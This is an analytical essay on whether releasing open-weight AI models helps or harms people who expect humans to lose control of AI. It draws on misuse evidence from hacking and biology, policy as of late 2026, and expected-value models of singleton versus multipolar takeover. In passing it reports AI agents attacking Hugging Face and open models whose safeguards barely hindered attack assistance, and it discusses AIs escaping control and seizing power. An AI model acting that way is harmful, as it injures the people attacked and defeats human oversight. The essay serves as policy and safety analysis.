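In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but physicists learned this only by investigating. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed, and that even a harsh police state might not have saved the rest.

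Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

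The number of people who hold a capability matters because a few of them may be willing to misuse it. If one in a million people would use a weapon of mass destruction, a handful of holders is fairly safe, but a hundred million holders would include about a hundred who would use it. The damage from each use also matters. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

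AI could make other technologies easier to use in this way. Suppose each person who holds a sufficiently capable model without supervision has a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching an attack that would kill millions if nothing stopped it. The formula for the chance of at least one good AI also gives the yearly chance of at least one successful attack:

| People who hold the capability | No defence | Defence that stops 99% of attacks | Defence that improves in step with the number of holders |
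|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | practically 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes a defence that lets through every attack with 1,000 holders, one in a hundred with 100,000, and one in ten thousand with 10 million. A defence that always stops 99 per cent of attacks allows only a hundred times as many holders at the same risk. With 10 million holders, it leaves a yearly risk of 9.5 per cent, or about 63 per cent over a decade.

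Nobody knows the chance per holder, and the holders' chances aren't independent. One published recipe could make attacks easier for all of them, and one flaw in a shared defence could let all their attacks through. Still, the calculation gives very different results for different forms of diffusion. Five closed laboratories might together have a few thousand staff with unsupervised access, while a published model could reach millions of people.

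Defences against hacking may be able to keep pace, since one software patch protects every computer that installs it and defenders can search for flaws with the same models as attackers. Disease is harder to defend against because someone has to make a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time, while the pathogen copies itself. The same published model could therefore cause tolerable harm through hacking but disastrous harm through disease.

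### Evidence on hacking

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones that suit a technically minded beginner to ones that usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

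The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may exaggerate what the models could do against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and their safeguards hardly got in the way. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

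AISI warned that its estimate didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April 2026. A newer test suggests they hadn't yet. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

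Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike linked a DeepSeek model to attacks on organisations in 14 countries. It is unclear how much the model added to the hackers' existing abilities. Closed models aren't safe by default either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI.

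### Evidence on biology

The best evidence on biological misuse comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The tasks stood in for the steps needed to build a virus from its known genetic sequence.

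Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. AI users reached more of the intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong advice on the hardest design task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

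Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Participants also worked alone for eight weeks, whereas the case that worries Bostrom involves a semi-skilled team with a year to spend. The models date from mid-2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts some models up to 60 per cent above its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, and describes them as increasingly able to help during laboratory work. The trial shows that such scores can mean little for a beginner in the laboratory, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

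Even a modest increase in each person's chance of success matters when many people have the capability. In the worked example, if AI made each of 100,000 people 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk without defences would rise from 9.5 to about 13 per cent. Most of this risk comes from the number of people who could already succeed, so the case against publishing a model depends on how much risk the model adds.

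### Head starts and defensive acceleration

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed model before criminals have an open model as good. Anthropic has released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for this kind of work. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

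Defenders' head start is a problem for pessimists about control who favour diffusion, because it comes partly from the lag that diffusion is supposed to remove. If open models were only a few weeks behind the leader, defenders would have only those weeks to prepare. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gains little from a six-month lead and nothing from a three-week one.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and more secure software. He thinks that places that are easy to defend can stay free without a powerful central authority. In the worked example, his plan is a way to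 make defences improve as fast as the number of holders grows. Air filters are especially useful because they work against an airborne disease whether a person or an AI created it.

Buterin was less hopeful about keeping many superintelligent AIs in balance. He had seen how hard Ethereum's developers had to work to stop any one part of their system from becoming dominant. He also feared that even if several AIs did stay in balance, humans might end up as something like their pets. His proposal therefore gives pessimists a stronger case for defence than for spreading AI capabilities widely.

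### Waiting for the first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he is now neutral about open weights. His objection to OpenAI's original plan assumed that anyone with the code could run their own leading laboratory. Progress has since turned out to need vast computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily improve on it. He also sees value in open weights, because without them people might depend on a few companies for the technology that runs their lives.

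He expects that criminals will misuse open models and that governments will then ban them. Politicians dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one happens. People have to act before an AI takeover because an AI planning one would try to give no warning. Hackers, however, would cause billions of dollars of damage, which would be plenty of warning. He thinks bioterrorists would also give warning, because most are bad at carrying out attacks. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and AI would double these groups' effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand.

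Alexander admits that progress from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective might be so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. That increase takes about nine doublings. If each took four months, the increase would take three years, and if attacks happened about once a year on average, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one warning. If each took one month, the chance would be only 53 per cent. A pessimist who expects AI to improve itself quickly should therefore trust warnings less than Alexander does.

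His argument also depends on a ban working after the warning. A ban can stop the next model from becoming public, but it can't recall what people have already downloaded. The plan is reasonable if the first model to prompt a warning isn't yet capable of mass killing, and much worse if later improvements come from cheap additions to models that are already public.

### Monopoly and policing

Keeping capable AI in a few hands creates a risk of misuse by those few. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of hacking and biological weapons seriously but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work with the best models. He describes an Anthropic policy that could have quietly made the company's model less helpful to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped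 the policy after criticism. Konwinski wants a well-funded public research project with access to the best models, but says he doesn't want openness at all costs.

The episode was minor, but a government with the only superintelligence could do much worse, and citizens would have no rival power to turn to. Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world are extremely effective policing and global governance, which would be very dangerous if misused. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies sell synthetic DNA so that nobody else needs to own a machine that makes it.

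Some opponents of wide diffusion reply that those measures won't be enough. Defenders would need a defence against every cheap weapon that a superintelligence could design, and a single gap could be fatal. Nuclear deterrence works partly because few states have the weapons and all of them have something to lose. Inspecting every laboratory on Earth might take more intrusive power than restricting the most capable AIs, and whoever enforces the restrictions must be stronger than those who want to break them. On this view some concentration is unavoidable, and the task is to spread political control over a few powerful AIs among more people, much as a long chain of command stops any one officer from launching a nuclear missile.

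This is a strong argument against giving everyone an unrestricted superintelligence, but it doesn't require a single holder. Its supporters usually imagine an American project and a Chinese one, perhaps with a few more for other groups of countries, which agree to stop everyone else. This still allows much of what the pessimist wants, because a handful of separate projects can supply rival AIs with different values. But the argument assumes the AIs obey their governments. If they don't, the AIs that escaped control would run the police force, and the surveillance built to catch terrorists would help them control everyone.

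### Law and policy at the end of 2026

The United States has mostly chosen to promote its own open models. In August 2026, Hess (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary safety review of advanced models would exclude open ones. Hess specifies that the exemption covers models by American companies. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

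Competition with China explains much of this. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by Republicans in the House of Representatives. In August, 60 per cent of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren thinks the report is vague about the security risks and that the main danger is commercial dependence. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes protecting leading laboratories from competition law if they regularly publish capable models that pass an independent risk evaluation.

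Restrictions would face legal and practical obstacles. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at certain chokepoints. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

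The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban open weights, and it exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with roughly half that amount. The threshold alone would therefore miss some capable open models, though the European Commission can also place models below it in this category.

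China, whose companies publish most of the leading open models, proposed new export controls in October 2026, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ training calculations, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. It exempts technology already public through open-source release, and foreign customers could still use Chinese models through the models' developers. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register the listed technologies since October.

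Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the proposal leaves future access to Chinese weights uncertain. Developers are already more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If this continues, the supply of open models could shrink even while American politicians try to expand it.

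### What misuse means to a pessimist

For someone who expects humans to lose control anyway, how much misuse matters depends on when a catastrophe comes and how complete it is. Today's AIs need people to run power stations and make chips. If an engineered disease killed everyone before AIs could do this work themselves, the AIs would stop running too. Pessimists who favour many AIs in the hope that at least one will create something valuable would then have no AI left to do so.

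Most catastrophes caused by misuse would fall far short of human extinction. If one killed 15 per cent of the population, billions of people would survive, and they would probably resume AI development after some delay. Safety research might catch up during that delay, or poorer and more frightened governments might handle the same problem with less care.

Once AIs can maintain themselves, a disease that killed most humans would leave them in control without a fight. An unaligned AI could use the same weapons as a terrorist, so a world that small groups could easily destroy would also be easy for an AI to seize. Better defences would protect people from both, and even people who expect these defences to fail eventually have good reason to support them.

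A smaller disaster could also help to create the single winner that pessimists supported open weights to prevent. If Alexander is right about how governments react, the first serious attack with an open model would bring emergency bans, and perhaps the transfer of all advanced AI to one national project. This is less likely with a few closed laboratories under different governments, because each can withdraw a dangerous model before politicians decide that only one laboratory should exist.

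## How pessimistic one must be for diffusion to pay

Diffusion could lead to a better future if humans lose control, but it could also make them more likely to lose it. A short calculation can combine the two effects, although every input is a guess.

Let L be the chance of losing control and s the chance that a singleton results if humans do lose it. Give a future under human control the value 1, a future under a singleton 0 and a multipolar takeover 0.1. The expected value is then

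(1 − L) + L × (1 − s) × 0.1.

A pessimist might put L at 0.90 and s at 0.7. Humans then have a 10 per cent chance of keeping control, which adds 0.1 to the expected value, and a 27 per cent chance of losing it to several AIs, which adds 0.027. Almost four-fifths of the total, 0.127, comes from the chance that humans keep control, even though the pessimist thinks that chance is only one in ten.

Suppose that diffusion shortens the leader's head start enough to cut s from 0.7 to 0.4. If L stayed at 0.90, the value would rise to 0.154. But rivalry and extra chances of failure may push L up, and diffusion is worthwhile only if L ends no higher than about 0.929. A rise of less than three percentage points in the chance of losing control would therefore cancel the benefit of cutting the chance of a singleton by 30 points.

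For someone whose starting L is above about 0.969, diffusion is the better choice whatever it does to L. Even if diffusion made loss of control certain, its value would be 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is more than that person expects without it.

### How much control diffusion destroys

Three points is a large part of a 10 per cent chance of keeping control and a tiny part of an 80 per cent chance. It is therefore easier to ask what share of the remaining chance diffusion would destroy. With the same values as before, each answer implies a minimum level of pessimism:

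| Share of the remaining chance of control that diffusion destroys | Diffusion pays if L is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| All of it | 0.97 |

Models of AI races give some idea of which row is realistic. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to ten cuts the chance of avoiding disaster from 33 to 18 per cent if teams know each other's strength, recklessness can make up for any lack of talent and enmity is 0.5. This removes 45 per cent of that chance, so diffusion would be worthwhile only if L were above 0.93, and the risk with five teams is only 0.67. The same model also has cases in which extra teams add no risk, because talent matters far more than recklessness and no team knows how its strength compares with the others'.

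Diffusion might even lower L. The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concludes that, for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them for safety work and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so its argument doesn't require pessimism. At L = 0.30, lowering L by one percentage point helps about as much as cutting s from 0.7 to 0.4.

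The size of the benefit is uncertain. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. The essay itself predicts that open weights will become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, or can survive and copy themselves without help.

A pessimist who wants to use open weights to prevent a singleton has a problem, because only a release at or near the frontier would cut s by much, and the essay predicts that frontier models will become too dangerous to publish.

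### Adding misuse

Let m be the extra chance that misuse ends civilisation, and any AIs that depend on it, before anyone or anything takes over. The value with diffusion becomes

(1 − m) × [(1 − L) + L × (1 − s) × 0.1].

If diffusion leaves L at 0.90, it is still worthwhile as long as m is below about 18 per cent. If it raises L to 0.92, the limit on m falls to 6 per cent. With misuse possible, diffusion is also no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile for extreme pessimists. If diffusion makes loss of control certain, someone who puts L at 0.98 should accept it only if m is below about 18 per cent.

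The forum essay estimates that publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19. Even if all the deaths came from disasters that killed everyone, the chance of such a disaster would be about 1 in 80,000 a year, so m would be well under 1 per cent over several decades. Later models that can design new pathogens could raise m a great deal.

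Misuse therefore has little effect on this calculation at that level of capability, but only because it leaves out everything short of total ruin. A million expected deaths in ten years would matter greatly to anyone who cares about people alive today. The essay calls this "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for such releases, though it also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against them.

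### What a multipolar takeover is worth

The result depends more on the guess that a multipolar takeover is worth 0.1 than on any other guess. In the next table, a singleton takeover is still worth 0, s still falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and there is still no misuse.

| Value of a multipolar takeover | Highest L at which diffusion still pays, starting from 0.90 | Starting L above which diffusion pays whatever it does to L |
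|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.903 | 0.997 |
| 0 (same as a singleton) | 0.900 | never |
| −0.1 (worse than a singleton) | 0.875 | never |

If takeover by many AIs is no better than takeover by one, diffusion can be worthwhile only if it makes humans more likely to stay in control. If takeover by many is worse, perhaps because of threats or endless competition, then the more certain someone is that humans will lose control, the more they should favour a single dominant AI.

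The earlier examples with five AIs fall on both sides of this line. When a tenth of AIs are good, a tenth are rivals for resources and the rest trade, the five are worth 0.34 and a single AI 0.10. Diffusion could then raise L from 0.90 to about 0.986 and still be worthwhile. When good AIs spend as they go and their competitors reinvest everything, the five are worth 0.003, and diffusion would have to lower L to about 0.873 to be worthwhile.

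Some critics expect having many AIs to be worth about the same as having one dominant AI. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft doubted that exactly one of ten AIs would be friendly. If the chance of successful alignment jumps from nearly zero to nearly one as methods improve, then in most possible worlds either all ten AIs are friendly or none are, so the extra AIs add almost no value.

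The more diffusion reduces s, the more it can raise L and still be worthwhile. If diffusion cut s only from 0.7 to 0.65, it could raise L from 0.90 to at most 0.905. If it ruled out a singleton altogether, it could raise L to 0.97. So a pessimist can be quite wrong about s without changing the direction of the argument, but the argument reverses if many AIs are not better than one.

Human control may be worth less than people assume, as MacAskill believes, but only the ratios between the values of the outcomes matter here. If human control achieved a tenth of the possible value and a multipolar takeover a hundredth, the ratio would still be 0.1.

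He also argues, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable, so its future is probably worse than that of a world that was never in danger. The worlds that would lose control only because of diffusion are also close calls, so they may be worth less than 1. If they were worth 0.5, diffusion could raise L from 0.90 by about six points, instead of three, before it stopped being worthwhile. This is one of the better reasons to think that the thresholds above are too strict.

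### When the pessimist is wrong

L partly reflects uncertainty about how hard it is to keep control. Someone who sets L at 0.90 may think there is a 90% chance that the situation is hopeless and a 10% chance that control is quite achievable. Suppose that in the hopeless case humans lose control whatever anyone does, and that in the other case they keep it unless diffusion prevents this, which it does half the time.

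Diffusion raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.06 in a hopeless world but lowers it from 1 to 0.53 in a winnable one. The loss is almost 16 times the gain, so diffusion raises the overall expected value only if more than 94 per cent of worlds are hopeless.

The harm from a mistake is just as lopsided. If a pessimist believes that 95 per cent of worlds are hopeless, diffusion seems to offer a gain of 0.005. If the true figure is 80 per cent, it brings a loss of 0.07, or 14 times as much. The opposite mistake, holding back when 95 per cent of worlds really are hopeless, gives up only the 0.005. Diffusion can't do much harm in worlds that were lost anyway, so nearly all the harm falls in the worlds where caution would have worked, which the pessimist has stopped considering.

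Doubt about their estimate should therefore make pessimists more cautious. Such doubt matters less for someone who thinks that diffusion would hardly affect control even in a winnable world. If diffusion destroyed control in one winnable world in twenty instead of one in two, it would be worthwhile with 61 per cent of worlds hopeless.

### The most pessimistic person decides

People who could publish a powerful model will disagree about L, and only one of them has to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each will act if they estimate that the step's value is positive. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but the person who acts tends to be the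 one who has overestimated most.

If the step's true value is −1 and each person's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

The same applies to estimates of L. Suppose that the true value of L is 0.90 and that diffusion would halve the remaining chance of control, so that it is worthwhile only if L is above 0.94. If each developer's estimate has a standard deviation of three points, each has a 9 per cent chance of estimating L above 0.94. With five developers able to publish a frontier model, the chance that at least one does so is 38 per cent. With twenty, it is 85 per cent. Staff could also leak the weights. If a thousand people have access, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding that a leak would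 serve humanity, the chance that at least one decides to leak them is 63 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse is worse when a decision is irreversible, and even supporters of open weights accept that publishing them is. Microsoft (2026) supports open models but concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the developer alone decides whether to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release an advanced model.

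The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an uncomfortable precedent for the pessimist, because he had good motives and a reasonable fear, and he acted on the belief that the worst was coming anyway. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

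#### Correcting for the curse

One remedy that needs no communication is for each person to ask, before acting, what the step would be worth if their estimate were the most favourable among everyone able to take it. In one of the paper's examples, a person who alone can act should do so on any estimate above 0, but if two people can act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on one above 1. A pessimist with access to frontier weights should treat the restraint of everyone else with access as evidence against releasing them. This evidence is weaker than in the model, though, because companies also keep weights secret to make money.

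Another remedy is to defer to existing laws or to a vote while keeping one's own opinion. If only those able to publish a frontier model can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build and went to work on something else. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and mention the case for giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents, when it affects only those who fail to allow for it. That is fair, but few people who feel strongly that humanity is doomed are likely to lower their estimate of the risk because others disagree.

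*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have done the world a great deal of good, and cites the original paper's admission that a rule against acting alone might have done harm in the past. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggest that history's many acts of defiance may amount to one big bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed. If so, we can learn little from that record about a technology that could end the run of successes.

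The draft also contains an objection, later dropped from the paper, that a rule of deferring to one's peers helps groups that are already powerful. If any member of a criminal cartel could wreck it by leaving, the public would be better off if members left easily. Open weights raise the same problem, since a rule that the leading AI companies should defer to each other could suit those companies very well. The forum essay on biological weapons avoids this by looking outside the industry. It calls the release of such a model "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed and representative citizens' assembly, has decided on it. A pessimist who takes the curse seriously has more reason to argue before such a body than to publish or leak.

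### Plural values without wide release

Diffusion is only a means of getting several independent value systems into the future. Other ways of doing so might cost less control.

A few supervised developers could compete with the leader without everyone having access to the leader's model. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly, in which a small number of AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, from a world with so many AIs that market forces and evolution dominate. The oligopoly provides most of the protection against a single winner, with less of the selection that could erode good values.

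If a handful of developers cut s only to 0.5 and raised L from 0.90 to 0.91, the value would be about 0.136. If wide diffusion cut s to 0.4 but raised L to 0.925, the value would be about 0.131. The handful of developers would be better despite the smaller cut in s, because they would add less risk of losing control.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about AIs that obey their owners, reaches a similar view with a different argument. It compares the spread of self-improving AIs to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the number of players keeps growing and whoever attacks first probably wins. It suggests that humanity might survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". The best hope it offers is that the leaders agree early on a moratorium, enforce it with their AIs, and then build one AI with good values.

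This arrangement gives up broad access, and it relies on the supervisors. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) objects to measures that reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few, because rule by a small unelected group would be bad even if people were rich. The essay accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For a pessimist, another drawback is that three or four developers with similar data may produce AIs with only one or two value systems among them.

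#### One AI that serves a compromise

A single project could build an AI that follows an agreed mixture of values. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a parliament of moral theories inside the AI. If careful reflection would lead half of humanity to favour the greatest total wellbeing, 30 per cent to count only effects on particular people and 20 per cent to value only lives above a certain standard, the theories would get votes in those proportions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on this compromise would be more than ten times as good as one that nobody steers towards any moral aim, but less than a tenth as good as one that follows the correct moral view. The compromise would also leave nearby space to existing human values.

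The essay proposes handing over power only to AIs that people had tested and found to be aligned, coherent and good at philosophy. Humans would give up most of their say, with no fallback if the AI turned out badly, which a pessimist expects. Even so, a modest chance of success changes the comparison. If a singleton had a one-in-five chance of following a compromise, and the compromise was worth half as much as human control, a singleton would be worth 0.1 on average. That equals the value of a multipolar takeover in the main example, so diffusion could help only through L. Work on what a lone AI would value might therefore achieve as much as work to prevent one, without requiring anyone to publish weights.

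#### Different targets for different models

Developers could also train their models towards different values. If that made the models' successes and failures more independent, it would raise the chance of at least one good AI without extra developers or any releases.

There seems to be no detailed proposal for this. The nearest work is Forethought's on moral diversity among powerholders. It describes "superreflectors", powerholders who would have their AIs build the best case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones, in search of insights that others would accept. One superreflector might find most of what a crowd of people with unusual values would contribute, and the idea would also suit a single AI.

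Each developer would have to aim at values it thinks second best, or persuade itself that it had drawn the best ones, and customers might not want AIs with those values. More varied targets also raise the chance that some AI wants to destroy what others value. If training misses its target, as a pessimist believes, varied data and methods would probably help more than varied aims.

#### Values that make AIs easy to bargain with

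Having several AIs is much better than having one only if the bad ones are easily satisfied. A developer could therefore try to make its AI content with modest resources, willing to trade and unwilling to make threats, in case deeper attempts at alignment fail. This could also help if one AI became dominant, because an easily satisfied AI might leave something for humans.

Developers who made AIs easily satisfied would give up an AI's ambition to do good on a vast scale, and most of space could go unused. The AIs' modesty also might not last. Forethought notes that people who care little about distant galaxies today may come to want them after they reflect, satisfy their smaller wishes or find ways to benefit personally from enormous wealth, and the same could happen to AIs. Competition would also favour AIs that wanted more, so the modest values would matter most in the first years after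 a takeover.
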